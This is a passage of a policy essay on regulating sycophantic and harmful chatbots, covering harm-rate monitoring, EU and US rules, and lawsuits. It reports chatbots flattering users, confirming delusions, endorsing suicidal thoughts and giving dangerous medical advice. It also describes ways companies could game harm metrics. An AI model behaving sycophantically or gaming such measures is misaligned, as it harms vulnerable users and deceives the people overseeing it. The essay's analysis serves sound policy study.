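Developers decide what to measure in their users' conversations and whether to publish it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies face competitive pressure to keep usage data private even when releasing it would serve the public, because rivals could use it to learn about their customers. Privacy is also a good reason for caution, but a company that would rather not know about harms could use it as an excuse.

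Outsiders therefore have to generalize from whatever the companies release. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations to all other chatbots because, as of May 2026, Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini, the second most widely used. Public collections of conversations help a little, though they don't record whether users later fell ill. Williams and colleagues found that simulations based on one such collection, WildChat, gave useful forecasts of how OpenAI's models would misbehave, though weaker than forecasts based on the company's own data.

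Published figures also depend on the company's definitions. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines its categories and methods. If the reported share of users in distress fell by half, outsiders couldn't tell whether users were doing better or the company had narrowed its definition of distress. To show which, the company would have to apply the old and new definitions to the same conversations and publish both results.

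## Duties to monitor and report rates of harm

A law can require a company to measure how often something harmful happens and to act when the rate passes a limit. Drinking water rules, for example, require suppliers to test tap water for lead and respond if they find too much, whether or not anyone has fallen ill. A similar duty for chatbots could address harms that can't be seen in any single conversation. Gomez and colleagues propose such a duty. They found that no AI framework had adopted the idea by April 2026, although several laws and voluntary codes contain parts of it.

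### Categories, monitoring and tolerances

The proposal has three steps, each of which depends on the one before. First, regulators and companies have to agree on categories of harm. At present OpenAI counts users who show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic counts conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. These categories overlap, but only OpenAI's describe the user's condition rather than what happens in a conversation. The companies also count different units, which changes the rate. If 1,000 people each have 20 conversations a week and one person has one troubling conversation, the rate is 0.1% of users but only 0.005% of conversations.

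The next step is continuous monitoring. Most of the figures that companies have published are snapshots, which can't show whether a problem is growing.

Only then can anyone set a tolerance, meaning a limit on the rate of a harm beyond which the company must report or act. Gomez and colleagues suggest three kinds of trigger. Suppose the normal rate is 76 per 100,000 conversations, which is what Anthropic's researchers found for severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. A company might have to report:

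- a sudden jump, for example to 110 within a month
- a sustained increase over a longer period, since a rate that grows by 2% a month never jumps but is 27% higher after a year
- any rate above a fixed limit, such as 100, however slowly it got there

Gomez and colleagues argue that the useful signal is an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm, not its mere presence. The distribution matters if, for instance, the number of cases stays level but more of them involve teenagers. But a rule based only on changes would miss a model that had flattered its users to a harmful degree from its first day, since its high rate would become the baseline, so a fixed limit is also needed.

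Baseline rates of harm take time to establish and probably require data from several companies. If regulators set tolerances before agreeing on how to categorize and monitor harms, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline.

### Precedents in finance

Banks' fraud tolerances became practical only after the international banking rules known as Basel II gave banks common categories for their losses.

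The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to group computer failures that have the same root cause, so ten short outages from one faulty program can count as a single large incident. According to Gomez and colleagues, DORA's thresholds include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and costs above €100,000.

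Using both a percentage and a number of clients makes the rule work for firms of very different sizes, because a percentage limit alone would allow the largest companies to harm the most people. At a bank with 200,000 clients, the 10% limit is 20,000 people and applies first. For a chatbot with a billion users, 10% would be 100 million people, so the limit of 100,000 applies first, at 0.01% of users.

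The Bank of England requires firms to set "impact tolerances", which define the point at which disruption becomes intolerable. A bank might decide, for example, that its customers can manage without card payments for four hours but no longer. Because the bank chooses the limit in advance, it can't decide after a six-hour failure that six hours was acceptable.

The comparison with banks is imperfect. When card payments fail, customers complain within minutes, so a bank with a lax tolerance is soon found out. But users of a sycophantic chatbot tend to give it good ratings, so regulators would have to set the tolerance for sycophancy themselves, or at least approve it.

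### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice already contains most of what a rule based on rates would need. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, signatories must decide in advance how much of each systemic risk is acceptable. They normally define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and may also include its tendencies. A company that treated sycophancy as a risk to public mental health could define a tier by how often its model confirms delusions. It would have to keep monitoring the model after release and restrict, repair or withdraw it if the risk became unacceptable.

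The Code could also stop an update like the one OpenAI released in April 2025. If further training materially changes a model's tendencies and undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable, the company must complete a new assessment and update its report to the AI Office before releasing the change. Even without such a change, a company must generally update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

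But the Code doesn't set any rates. Each company chooses its own criteria, and the monitoring methods the Code lists, such as collecting user feedback and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, are only examples. Companies send the full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

Every signatory must assess harmful manipulation, and the European Commission text emphasizes influence over many turns of conversation and influence that people can't reasonably detect. A hidden political slant fits that description well, although a slant absorbed in training, like sycophancy, may not count as "strategic".

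Signatories have discussed how to put these provisions into practice. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes the third meeting of their taskforce, which considered realistic scenarios for testing manipulation through chatbots, other applications and widely distributed AI-generated content. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that at the fourth meeting, on July 17, 2026, the AI Office explained how analysing a model's use after release can support monitoring. Such analysis can supply data for calculating rates of harm, but CADE doesn't report any agreement on a common measure.

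The fourth meeting also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company considers accepting more risk because a competitor has released something unsafe. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A company could make a similar argument for flattery, claiming that users would otherwise switch to a more flattering rival.

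### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to designated services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will have to assess and reduce ChatGPT's systemic risks, including risks to elections and to users' physical and mental well-being. It has until January 2027 to comply, so these duties were not yet binding in early December 2026.

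These duties may not cover every chatbot conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that the chatbot often answers without searching the web. The Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating ordinary chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but they consider the question open. The question matters a great deal for sycophancy, because a chatbot has little reason to search the web when someone asks who was right in a family quarrel.

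The DSA doesn't limit the rate of any harm either, but it gives outsiders more access than the Code does. Independent auditors will check OpenAI's compliance, and approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks and judge whether the company's remedies are adequate. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to publicly accessible data on ChatGPT's interface. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using approved access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers could ask OpenAI for monthly rates of sycophantic replies, though private conversations are much more sensitive than links to news.

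### Companion-chatbot laws

American states have begun to regulate chatbots that people use for companionship. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, as the first comprehensive state effort to regulate them for minors. The law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for customer service, productivity and similar purposes. ChatGPT probably isn't exempt, because many people also talk to it about their lives.

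Starting in July 2027, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline, and to describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The bill limits the report to these items, so readers won't have the number of users or conversations they would need to calculate a rate.

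Even if the count were reported as a rate, it would be hard to interpret. Suppose two companies have the same number of users, and one reports 100,000 referrals while the other reports 50,000. The second company's users may be in less distress, or its detector may miss half of those who need help. The report also counts only referrals, which the chatbot is supposed to provide, and leaves out replies that made a user's state worse.

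An earlier version of the bill came closer to measuring harm. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required regular independent audits and made companies count how often they detected users' suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot brought up the subject itself. Another analysis, from the California Legislature, mentions a ban on reward systems that encourage addictive use. None of these provisions is in the final law.

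Oregon and Washington passed laws in March 2026 that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to publish a yearly count of crisis referrals. This count has the same shortcomings as California's. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from giving minors rewards or affirmations "with the purpose of" reinforcing behaviour or prolonging use. That rule might not cover flattery that a model picked up accidentally in training. Oregon's definition of a companion is also narrower, covering only systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and carry on a continuing dialogue about personal matters.

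California went further in September 2026 by enacting SB 1119. OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to under-18s, including severe psychological harm, before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must take reasonable steps to reduce them (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*, which reproduces the text). Independent auditors will check compliance. By default, a child's chatbot can't draw on earlier conversations, and sessions are limited to an hour.

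SB 1119 also requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from praising or flattering a child more than the context warrants. A company that doesn't establish its users' ages must apply this and most of the other protections to everyone, so some adults may benefit too.

The law doesn't define excessive flattery. A June draft defined "sycophantic" as validating what a user wants "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The final wording may also not cover approval of what a user has done, which caused the harm in Cheng's experiments. For example, a chatbot could tell a teenager that a quarrel with a friend was entirely the friend's fault, without praising the teenager.

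### Voluntary release rules

Companies can also set their own limits. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release. A company can adopt such a rule much faster than a legislature can pass one, and can apply it to adults as well as children.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a company follows its own rule for blocking releases. They can test a released model, but they don't know what score would have led the company to block it, and a blocked release may leave no public trace. The public knows that some testers were uneasy about the April 2025 update only because OpenAI chose to mention it.

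The EU's Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. An evaluator could therefore repeat a company's sycophancy test, but would still need the company's own records to find out how often sycophancy occurs in real conversations.

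Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have most of the relevant data and the least incentive to report it, which they see as an argument for compulsory reporting. Voluntary disclosure can also put honest companies at a disadvantage, because a company that publishes a high rate of harm risks bad press that a rival avoids if it has never measured its own rate.

### An example rule for sycophancy

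The table sets out a rule that a regulator might adopt for the largest chatbots. All the limits are invented.

| | Before each release | Every month after release |
|---|---|---|
| **Metric** | Share of 10,000 test quarrels in which the model takes the side of whoever is writing | Conversations per 100,000 in which the model confirms a clear delusion or encourages a seriously harmful plan |
| **Tolerance** | 5% | 100 |
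| **Trigger** | A rate above 5% | A rate above 100, or a quarter above the average of the previous 12 months |
| **Response** | No release until the company has repaired the model | A report within 15 days, and a repair or a return to the previous version within 30 days if the model is the cause |

For the first metric, testers describe each quarrel to the model twice, in separate conversations, once from each person's point of view. If two sisters quarrel, for example, and the model tells each that she was right and the other was wrong, it has flattered at least one of them. Testers can therefore detect flattery without knowing who was to blame.

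The second metric measures what happens in real use, so it can rise because the model has changed or because more troubled people have started using the model. The test quarrels help tell these causes apart because they stay the same from one model to the next. If the monthly rate rises but the model's score on the quarrels doesn't, a change in users or topics is the more likely cause. The company would still have to report the increase, but it might respond by improving its help for distressed users instead of retraining the model.

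Ideally, regulators would base the tolerances on how much injury each rate causes, but nobody knows that yet, so they could start from the rates that good models achieve. Jiang's test of whether models reverse an opinion to please the user produced rates from 5% to 56%, which suggests that strict limits are often attainable. The monthly limit of 100 per 100,000 conversations is about a third above the rate of severe distortion potential measured in Claude conversations in December 2025. It would still permit a million such conversations out of every billion, so the largest services should probably face a lower limit, or an additional one expressed as a number of people.

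The April 2025 update was in use for only a few days, so a monthly count would have come too late to stop it. Running the test quarrels before release might have exposed the problem, because the flattery was so blatant.

### Objections to the rule

Random variation should rarely cause false alarms at large companies. Suppose the true rate is 76 per 100,000 and a company examines a random million conversations a month. It should find about 760 cases, and chance typically shifts that number by about 28, so chance alone would almost never push the count past the limit of 1,000.

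Misclassification matters more. Suppose the company uses a model to screen the conversations, and it catches 90% of the real cases but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It then flags about 1,683 conversations, of which 684 are real cases. If people check 1,000 of the flagged conversations, they can estimate the share that are real to within about 3 percentage points. Correcting for the missed 10% gives a total between roughly 700 and 820, which is accurate enough. But if the screening model catches only 70% of cases, the company would estimate 760 when the true figure is about 977, just below the limit. A regulator could check the catch rate by planting conversations whose correct classification it knows.

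Companies would have an incentive to improve the score without improving the model. They could train it to avoid phrases that the screening model recognizes, or to refuse to discuss personal problems at all, which would produce a perfect score without helping users. They could also make the product start new conversations more often. If each long conversation became three short ones and only one of them contained the harmful reply, the rate would fall by two thirds with no change in the model's behaviour. The regulator could make gaming harder, though not impossible, by keeping the test quarrels secret, replacing them regularly, and requiring companies to report refusals and the share of users affected.

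The rule would also reduce users' privacy. The company would send the regulator only totals, but somebody would have to read flagged conversations to check the screening, and these would be among the most private that people have. Reading only the conversations of users who agreed to it would protect everyone else, but people who agree may differ from those who don't. Following users for months would reveal gradual harm that a count of separate conversations misses, but the example rule leaves this out because it would also create a detailed record of people's mental health.

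Monitoring would cost a large company little. At the price Tamkin and colleagues gave for Clio, analysing a million conversations costs about $490. Checking 1,000 of them at five minutes each takes 83 hours. Small firms have a stronger objection. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the American Innovators Network argued that SB 1119 imposed disproportionate costs on startups, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's duties overly prescriptive and burdensome.

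A small firm would also learn little from monthly counts. With 50,000 conversations a month, it would expect 38 cases, give or take about 6, so it could hardly distinguish a 25% increase from chance. The Code allows simplified compliance for smaller companies, and a regulator could likewise require only the test quarrels from them. But then a small companion app with many lonely users could have a very high rate of harm and never have to measure it.

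The most serious objection is that the rule could give governments control over what models say. If officials decide which beliefs a chatbot may not confirm, they could add criticism of the government to the list. The test quarrels carry less of this risk because they measure whether a model's judgment depends on who is asking, which doesn't require an official view of the right answer. A published limit also gives officials less discretion than a ban on "excessive" flattery.

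The monthly count is more vulnerable because someone has to decide what counts as a delusion. Legislators could exclude political and religious beliefs and leave the classification to clinicians independent of the government. But excluding religious beliefs would leave out one of the distortions that Anthropic's researchers found, in which Claude endorsed a user's claim to be a prophet.

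## Liability and consumer protection

Monitoring rules cover only the harms that somebody has decided to measure. Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, can also apply to harms no regulator has thought of, so a company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent them. But lawsuits usually depend on one person who has lost enough to sue and can show who caused the loss, so they are poorly suited to diffuse harm.

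### Small losses and uncertain causes

If a chatbot's bad tax advice costs a million people $40 each, the total loss is $40 million, but nobody will pay a lawyer thousands of dollars to recover $40.

People with serious injuries have enough at stake to sue, but American courts normally require them to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. In the earlier example of a flaw that raises serious injuries from 10 to 11 per million users, the chance that the flaw caused any one injury is 1 in 11. If the only evidence is statistical, all 8,800 injured users lose, and the company pays nothing for the 800 injuries it caused.

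Victims who have only statistical evidence can win only if the flaw more than doubled their risk, so a company's liability jumps from nothing to every injury once the flaw passes that threshold. If 10 people per million would have been injured anyway, a company whose flaw injures 9 more owes nothing. If the flaw injures 11 more, all 21 victims can win, and the company also pays for the 10 injuries the flaw didn't cause.

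Conversation logs can make an individual case much stronger. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. If the logs support the allegation, the court won't need to know how often ChatGPT gives such advice. But someone who gradually fell out with their family after months of flattery from a chatbot would have no comparable exchange to cite.

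New European Union rules treat software as a product and cover medically recognized psychological harm. They apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. When technical complexity makes causation too difficult to prove, a court can presume it, but the victim must still show that the product likely caused the harm, and a 1 in 11 chance would hardly be enough.

### The FTC's unfairness test

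A public agency can sue over a practice without finding a victim who is willing to go to court. The main American consumer agency, the Federal Trade Commission or FTC, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In a 1980 letter to two senators, it explained that a practice is unfair if it causes an injury that meets three conditions, which Congress later wrote into law:

- The injury is substantial.
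- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.
- Consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.

In a footnote, the FTC added that an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people" or creates a significant risk of concrete harm. Most substantial injuries involve money, and some involve health or safety. Emotional harm doesn't ordinarily count, but the FTC allowed for extreme cases with a clear tangible injury, citing the ban on harassing late-night calls by debt collectors.

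When weighing benefits, the FTC also considers the burdens a remedy would place on society, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. It normally trusts consumers to avoid bad products, but it will act if a seller withholds important information or exploits highly susceptible people, such as by selling fake cures to cancer patients. It accepts that suing may be too expensive to be a practical way to avoid an injury.

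Sycophancy could meet the first condition if it led to injuries or lost savings. Damaged friendships probably wouldn't qualify, which makes the best experiments on sycophancy less useful here because they concern quarrels. Under the second condition, the FTC would have to weigh the comfort that flattery gives, but only as much of it as users would lose if the model were fixed.

Whether the third condition is met depends on the user. People who mistake flattery for an objective opinion can't easily avoid its effects, whereas people who knowingly choose an agreeable companion could have chosen another. Labelling a reply as AI-written didn't make it less influential in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The FTC would therefore have its best case against a company whose model often endorsed dangerous medical plans or confirmed delusions, especially if the company knew and hadn't told users.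 The FTC wouldn't have to prove that the company intended the flattery or identify the injured users.

The FTC rarely uses this power. An FTC speech on the power's history attributes this to the agency's misuse of it in the 1970s, which alarmed Congress and led to the 1980 letter. *The Folklore of Unfairness* (Herrine 2021) questions that standard explanation but agrees that the agency mostly reserves the power for egregious cases. The remedies are also limited. The FTC can order a company to stop, but it generally can't fine a first offender, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of winning refunds in court.

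### Class actions and mass torts

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim, so a million losses of $40 become one $40 million case. But the claims must have enough in common. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court recognized that class actions exist largely to make small claims worth bringing, but it rejected a settlement for a huge class of people exposed to asbestos. The class members had encountered different products for different lengths of time, and some had cancer while others had no symptoms.

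Users harmed by sycophancy would differ at least as much, since each had different conversations. A class action is more plausible when the company did the same thing to everyone. For example, subscribers might seek refunds if a company had advertised a flattering chatbot as impartial, though refunds would reflect the price they paid rather than the harm they suffered. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports a proposed class action from October 2026 over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

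Companies can often block class actions through their terms of service. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers complained of a $30.22 tax charge on phones advertised as free. The Supreme Court upheld a clause that required each customer to bring their claim alone in arbitration (a private hearing instead of a court). An arbitration clause also delayed one child's claims against the companion-chatbot company Character.AI until an arbitrator found that the clause didn't cover them, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

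A mass tort suits serious injuries better. The victims keep separate claims, but one judge handles the questions and evidence they share. After Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx, it faced about 27,000 lawsuits, and in 2007 it agreed to settle most of them for $4.85 billion. To qualify, claimants had to show they had suffered a heart attack or a stroke, had received at least 30 pills, and had probably taken some in the two weeks before the heart attack or stroke. These rules replaced individual proof of causation with a rough test, so some of the money must have gone to people who would have fallen ill anyway.

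The settlement came three years after the withdrawal and depended on clinical trials. Chatbots have no equivalent of a pill count. A chatbot settlement might instead require a medical diagnosis and logs in which the chatbot repeatedly endorsed the user's delusion, but this would exclude people who had deleted their conversations.

### Liability in proportion to risk

Courts could also make a company pay each victim in proportion to the chance that it caused the injury. In the example with 8,800 injuries, everyone would receive 1/11 of full compensation. If an injury is worth $500,000 on average, that is about $45,000 each and $400 million in total, which equals the value of the 800 injuries the flaw caused. The company would pay the right amount, but most of it would go to people the flaw hadn't hurt, and the 800 people it did hurt would receive far too little.

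Massachusetts's highest court approved a similar calculation in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). A doctor had failed to diagnose a patient's stomach cancer, and the jury found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time. It valued the death at $875,000 and awarded 37.5% of that, or $328,125. The court limited its ruling to medical malpractice, where doctors have survival statistics for each stage of a disease, and nobody has comparable figures for chatbot use.

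Market-share liability can help people who don't know which company's product harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer or precancerous growths after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, but they couldn't tell which of some 200 manufacturers had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed them to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug, and divided liability according to each company's share of the market. Some other states have rejected this approach. It would seldom help chatbot users, who usually know which chatbot they used but need to prove that it harmed them. It could help if several chatbots had encouraged a user's delusion, though logs would normally be better evidence than market shares.

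### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

Judges have refused to dismiss claims in several chatbot cases. These rulings mean only that the claims could succeed if the plaintiffs' allegations were true. They don't establish that a chatbot caused anyone's death.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death and unfair trade practices, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The judge also held that the app could count as a product, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports. If it does, people can sue over defects in it without proving that its maker was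 careless.

The companies disclosed in January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle this suit and four related ones. The terms are confidential and there is no fund for other victims, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. The settlements produced no finding about what the chatbot did.

A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December 1 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and worsened users' mental health. The parents of Adam Raine, for example, accuse OpenAI of defective design,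 failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI has denied that its products were responsible for Raine's death, Fortune (2026) reported.

Coordinating lawsuits doesn't remove the need to prove causation separately for each victim. One group of suits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a case over the deaths to continue alongside one in state court. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide that way (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

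In a case brought by a father over his son's suicide, Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing answers aren't suitable for product-liability claims, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This argument is weaker against claims about features that all users share. Rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings, for example, is a design decision, even though the resulting answers vary.

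### State and federal action

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Florida had sued in June, and Texas followed later in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent.

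The states' suits against OpenAI could be easier to win than a wrongful-death case, because a state can generally show that a company misled consumers without proving what happened to each of them. The allegation of manipulation is harder to prove. OpenAI describes the April 2025 update as a training accident, and the states would need internal documents or other evidence to show otherwise. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards.

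The states had just won a social media settlement in which Meta agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The settlement shows how expensive such claims can become, but it isn't a finding that Meta's products caused the harm.

Officials have also acted without suing. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. That December, dozens of attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They called for independent audits and asked companies to notify users who had received harmful outputs. Neither the orders nor the letter established that any company had broken the law.

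Such inquiries can reveal what a company knew. In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), three former officials of the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau list questions for developers, such as whether a company has compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic models to see which keeps more users or sells more subscriptions. A company that ran such a test and released the more sycophantic model because it did better on those measures would struggle to claim that the sycophancy was accidental.

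### Free speech

Companies argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars many of these claims. Their best precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two readers had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Users also have a right to receive information. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a warning that if the law didn't protect chatbots' output, governments could restrict what chatbots say about marriage or gender.

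At that early stage of the Garcia case, the judge found that the companies had failed to explain why words that a language model strings together are speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). The court in the mushroom case also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A medication schedule tailored to one patient is more like a chart, and a conversation about the meaning of life is more like a book.

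Courts can reduce the danger of censorship by asking only whether a model changes its judgment to please the user, as with the test quarrels in the example rule. This approach works less well for political bias, because a judge would have to decide what a balanced answer looks like before holding a company liable for a slanted one.

### Too much or too little deterrence

Liability could also make companies too cautious. The model in the earlier example prevents 1,000 serious injuries a year and causes 800. At $1 million per injury, full liability would cost its developer $800 million a year, with no credit for the injuries the model prevented. The company might have the model stop answering medical questions altogether, which would leave 200 more people injured each year.

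Claims for negligence or defective design partly answer this objection, because they usually depend on whether the company could have made the product safer at reasonable cost. Liability would encourage the company to fix a flaw if it could do so without losing the good advice, but the company would have a good defence if nobody knew how to fix it. Juries may still misjudge what was feasible, and a cautious company might prefer its model to say nothing about medicine.

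For diffuse harm, too little deterrence is probably a greater danger than too much. Suppose a fault causes 800 people an average of $1 million of harm each, but only 1 in 20 sues and wins. The company expects to pay $40 million, so it would lose money on a $50 million repair that would prevent $800 million of harm. State penalties for each violation can increase what the company expects to pay without requiring every victim to sue. With hundreds of millions of users, however, even a small penalty per person could bankrupt a company over a trivial fault.

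The threat of lawsuits has already changed products. In October 2025, before any court had found it liable, Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats. The ban probably protected some teenagers and took comfort away from others, but only the first effect counts in a lawsuit.

### Whether liability makes regulation unnecessary

Some people argue that liability makes special rules for AI unnecessary, because developers understand their models better than regulators do and courts can respond to actual harm instead of predicting it. In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when private parties know more about the risks than regulators do, but badly when those responsible can't pay for the harm or are unlikely to be sued.

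A developer that is liable for harm may be unable to pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Anyone with an unsettled claim against the company may now have to compete with its other creditors for payment. The largest developers could pay far more, but many of the harms they cause would never lead anyone to sue.

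| Harm | Likely plaintiff | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury after a recorded conversation | The victim or their family | Other possible causes |
| Injuries visible only in statistics | Nobody who can show the flaw hurt them | Less than a 50% chance of causation |
| Small financial losses | A class or a state | Differences between victims; arbitration clauses |
| False claims about a named person | That person | Proving fault and damage |
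| Estrangement after months of flattery | Very few people | Victims may blame each other |
| A slight shift in political opinion | Almost nobody | No identifiable loss; free speech |
| Loss of trust in an institution | Occasionally the institution | It must show a loss of its own |

The same kind of chatbot error can be easier or harder to sue over, depending on the harm it causes. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to someone, that person can sue for defamation. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge ordered Google to defend such a case over false AI statements about the activist Robby Starbuck. If a chatbot instead gives thousands of voters the wrong deadline, each may lose a vote, but a vote has no market price, and many of them will never learn why they missed the date.

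Institutions can sometimes sue for their own costs. More than 1,000 American school districts have brought claims that social media harmed students' mental health and strained school resources, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026). An election office could perhaps claim the cost of answering thousands of misinformed callers. But nobody could easily claim for a loss of trust in elections, because American federal courts usually turn away plaintiffs whose only injury is one that all citizens share. Even if the lawsuits that families and states are now bringing all succeed, what Smuha calls societal harm could therefore remain without a remedy.
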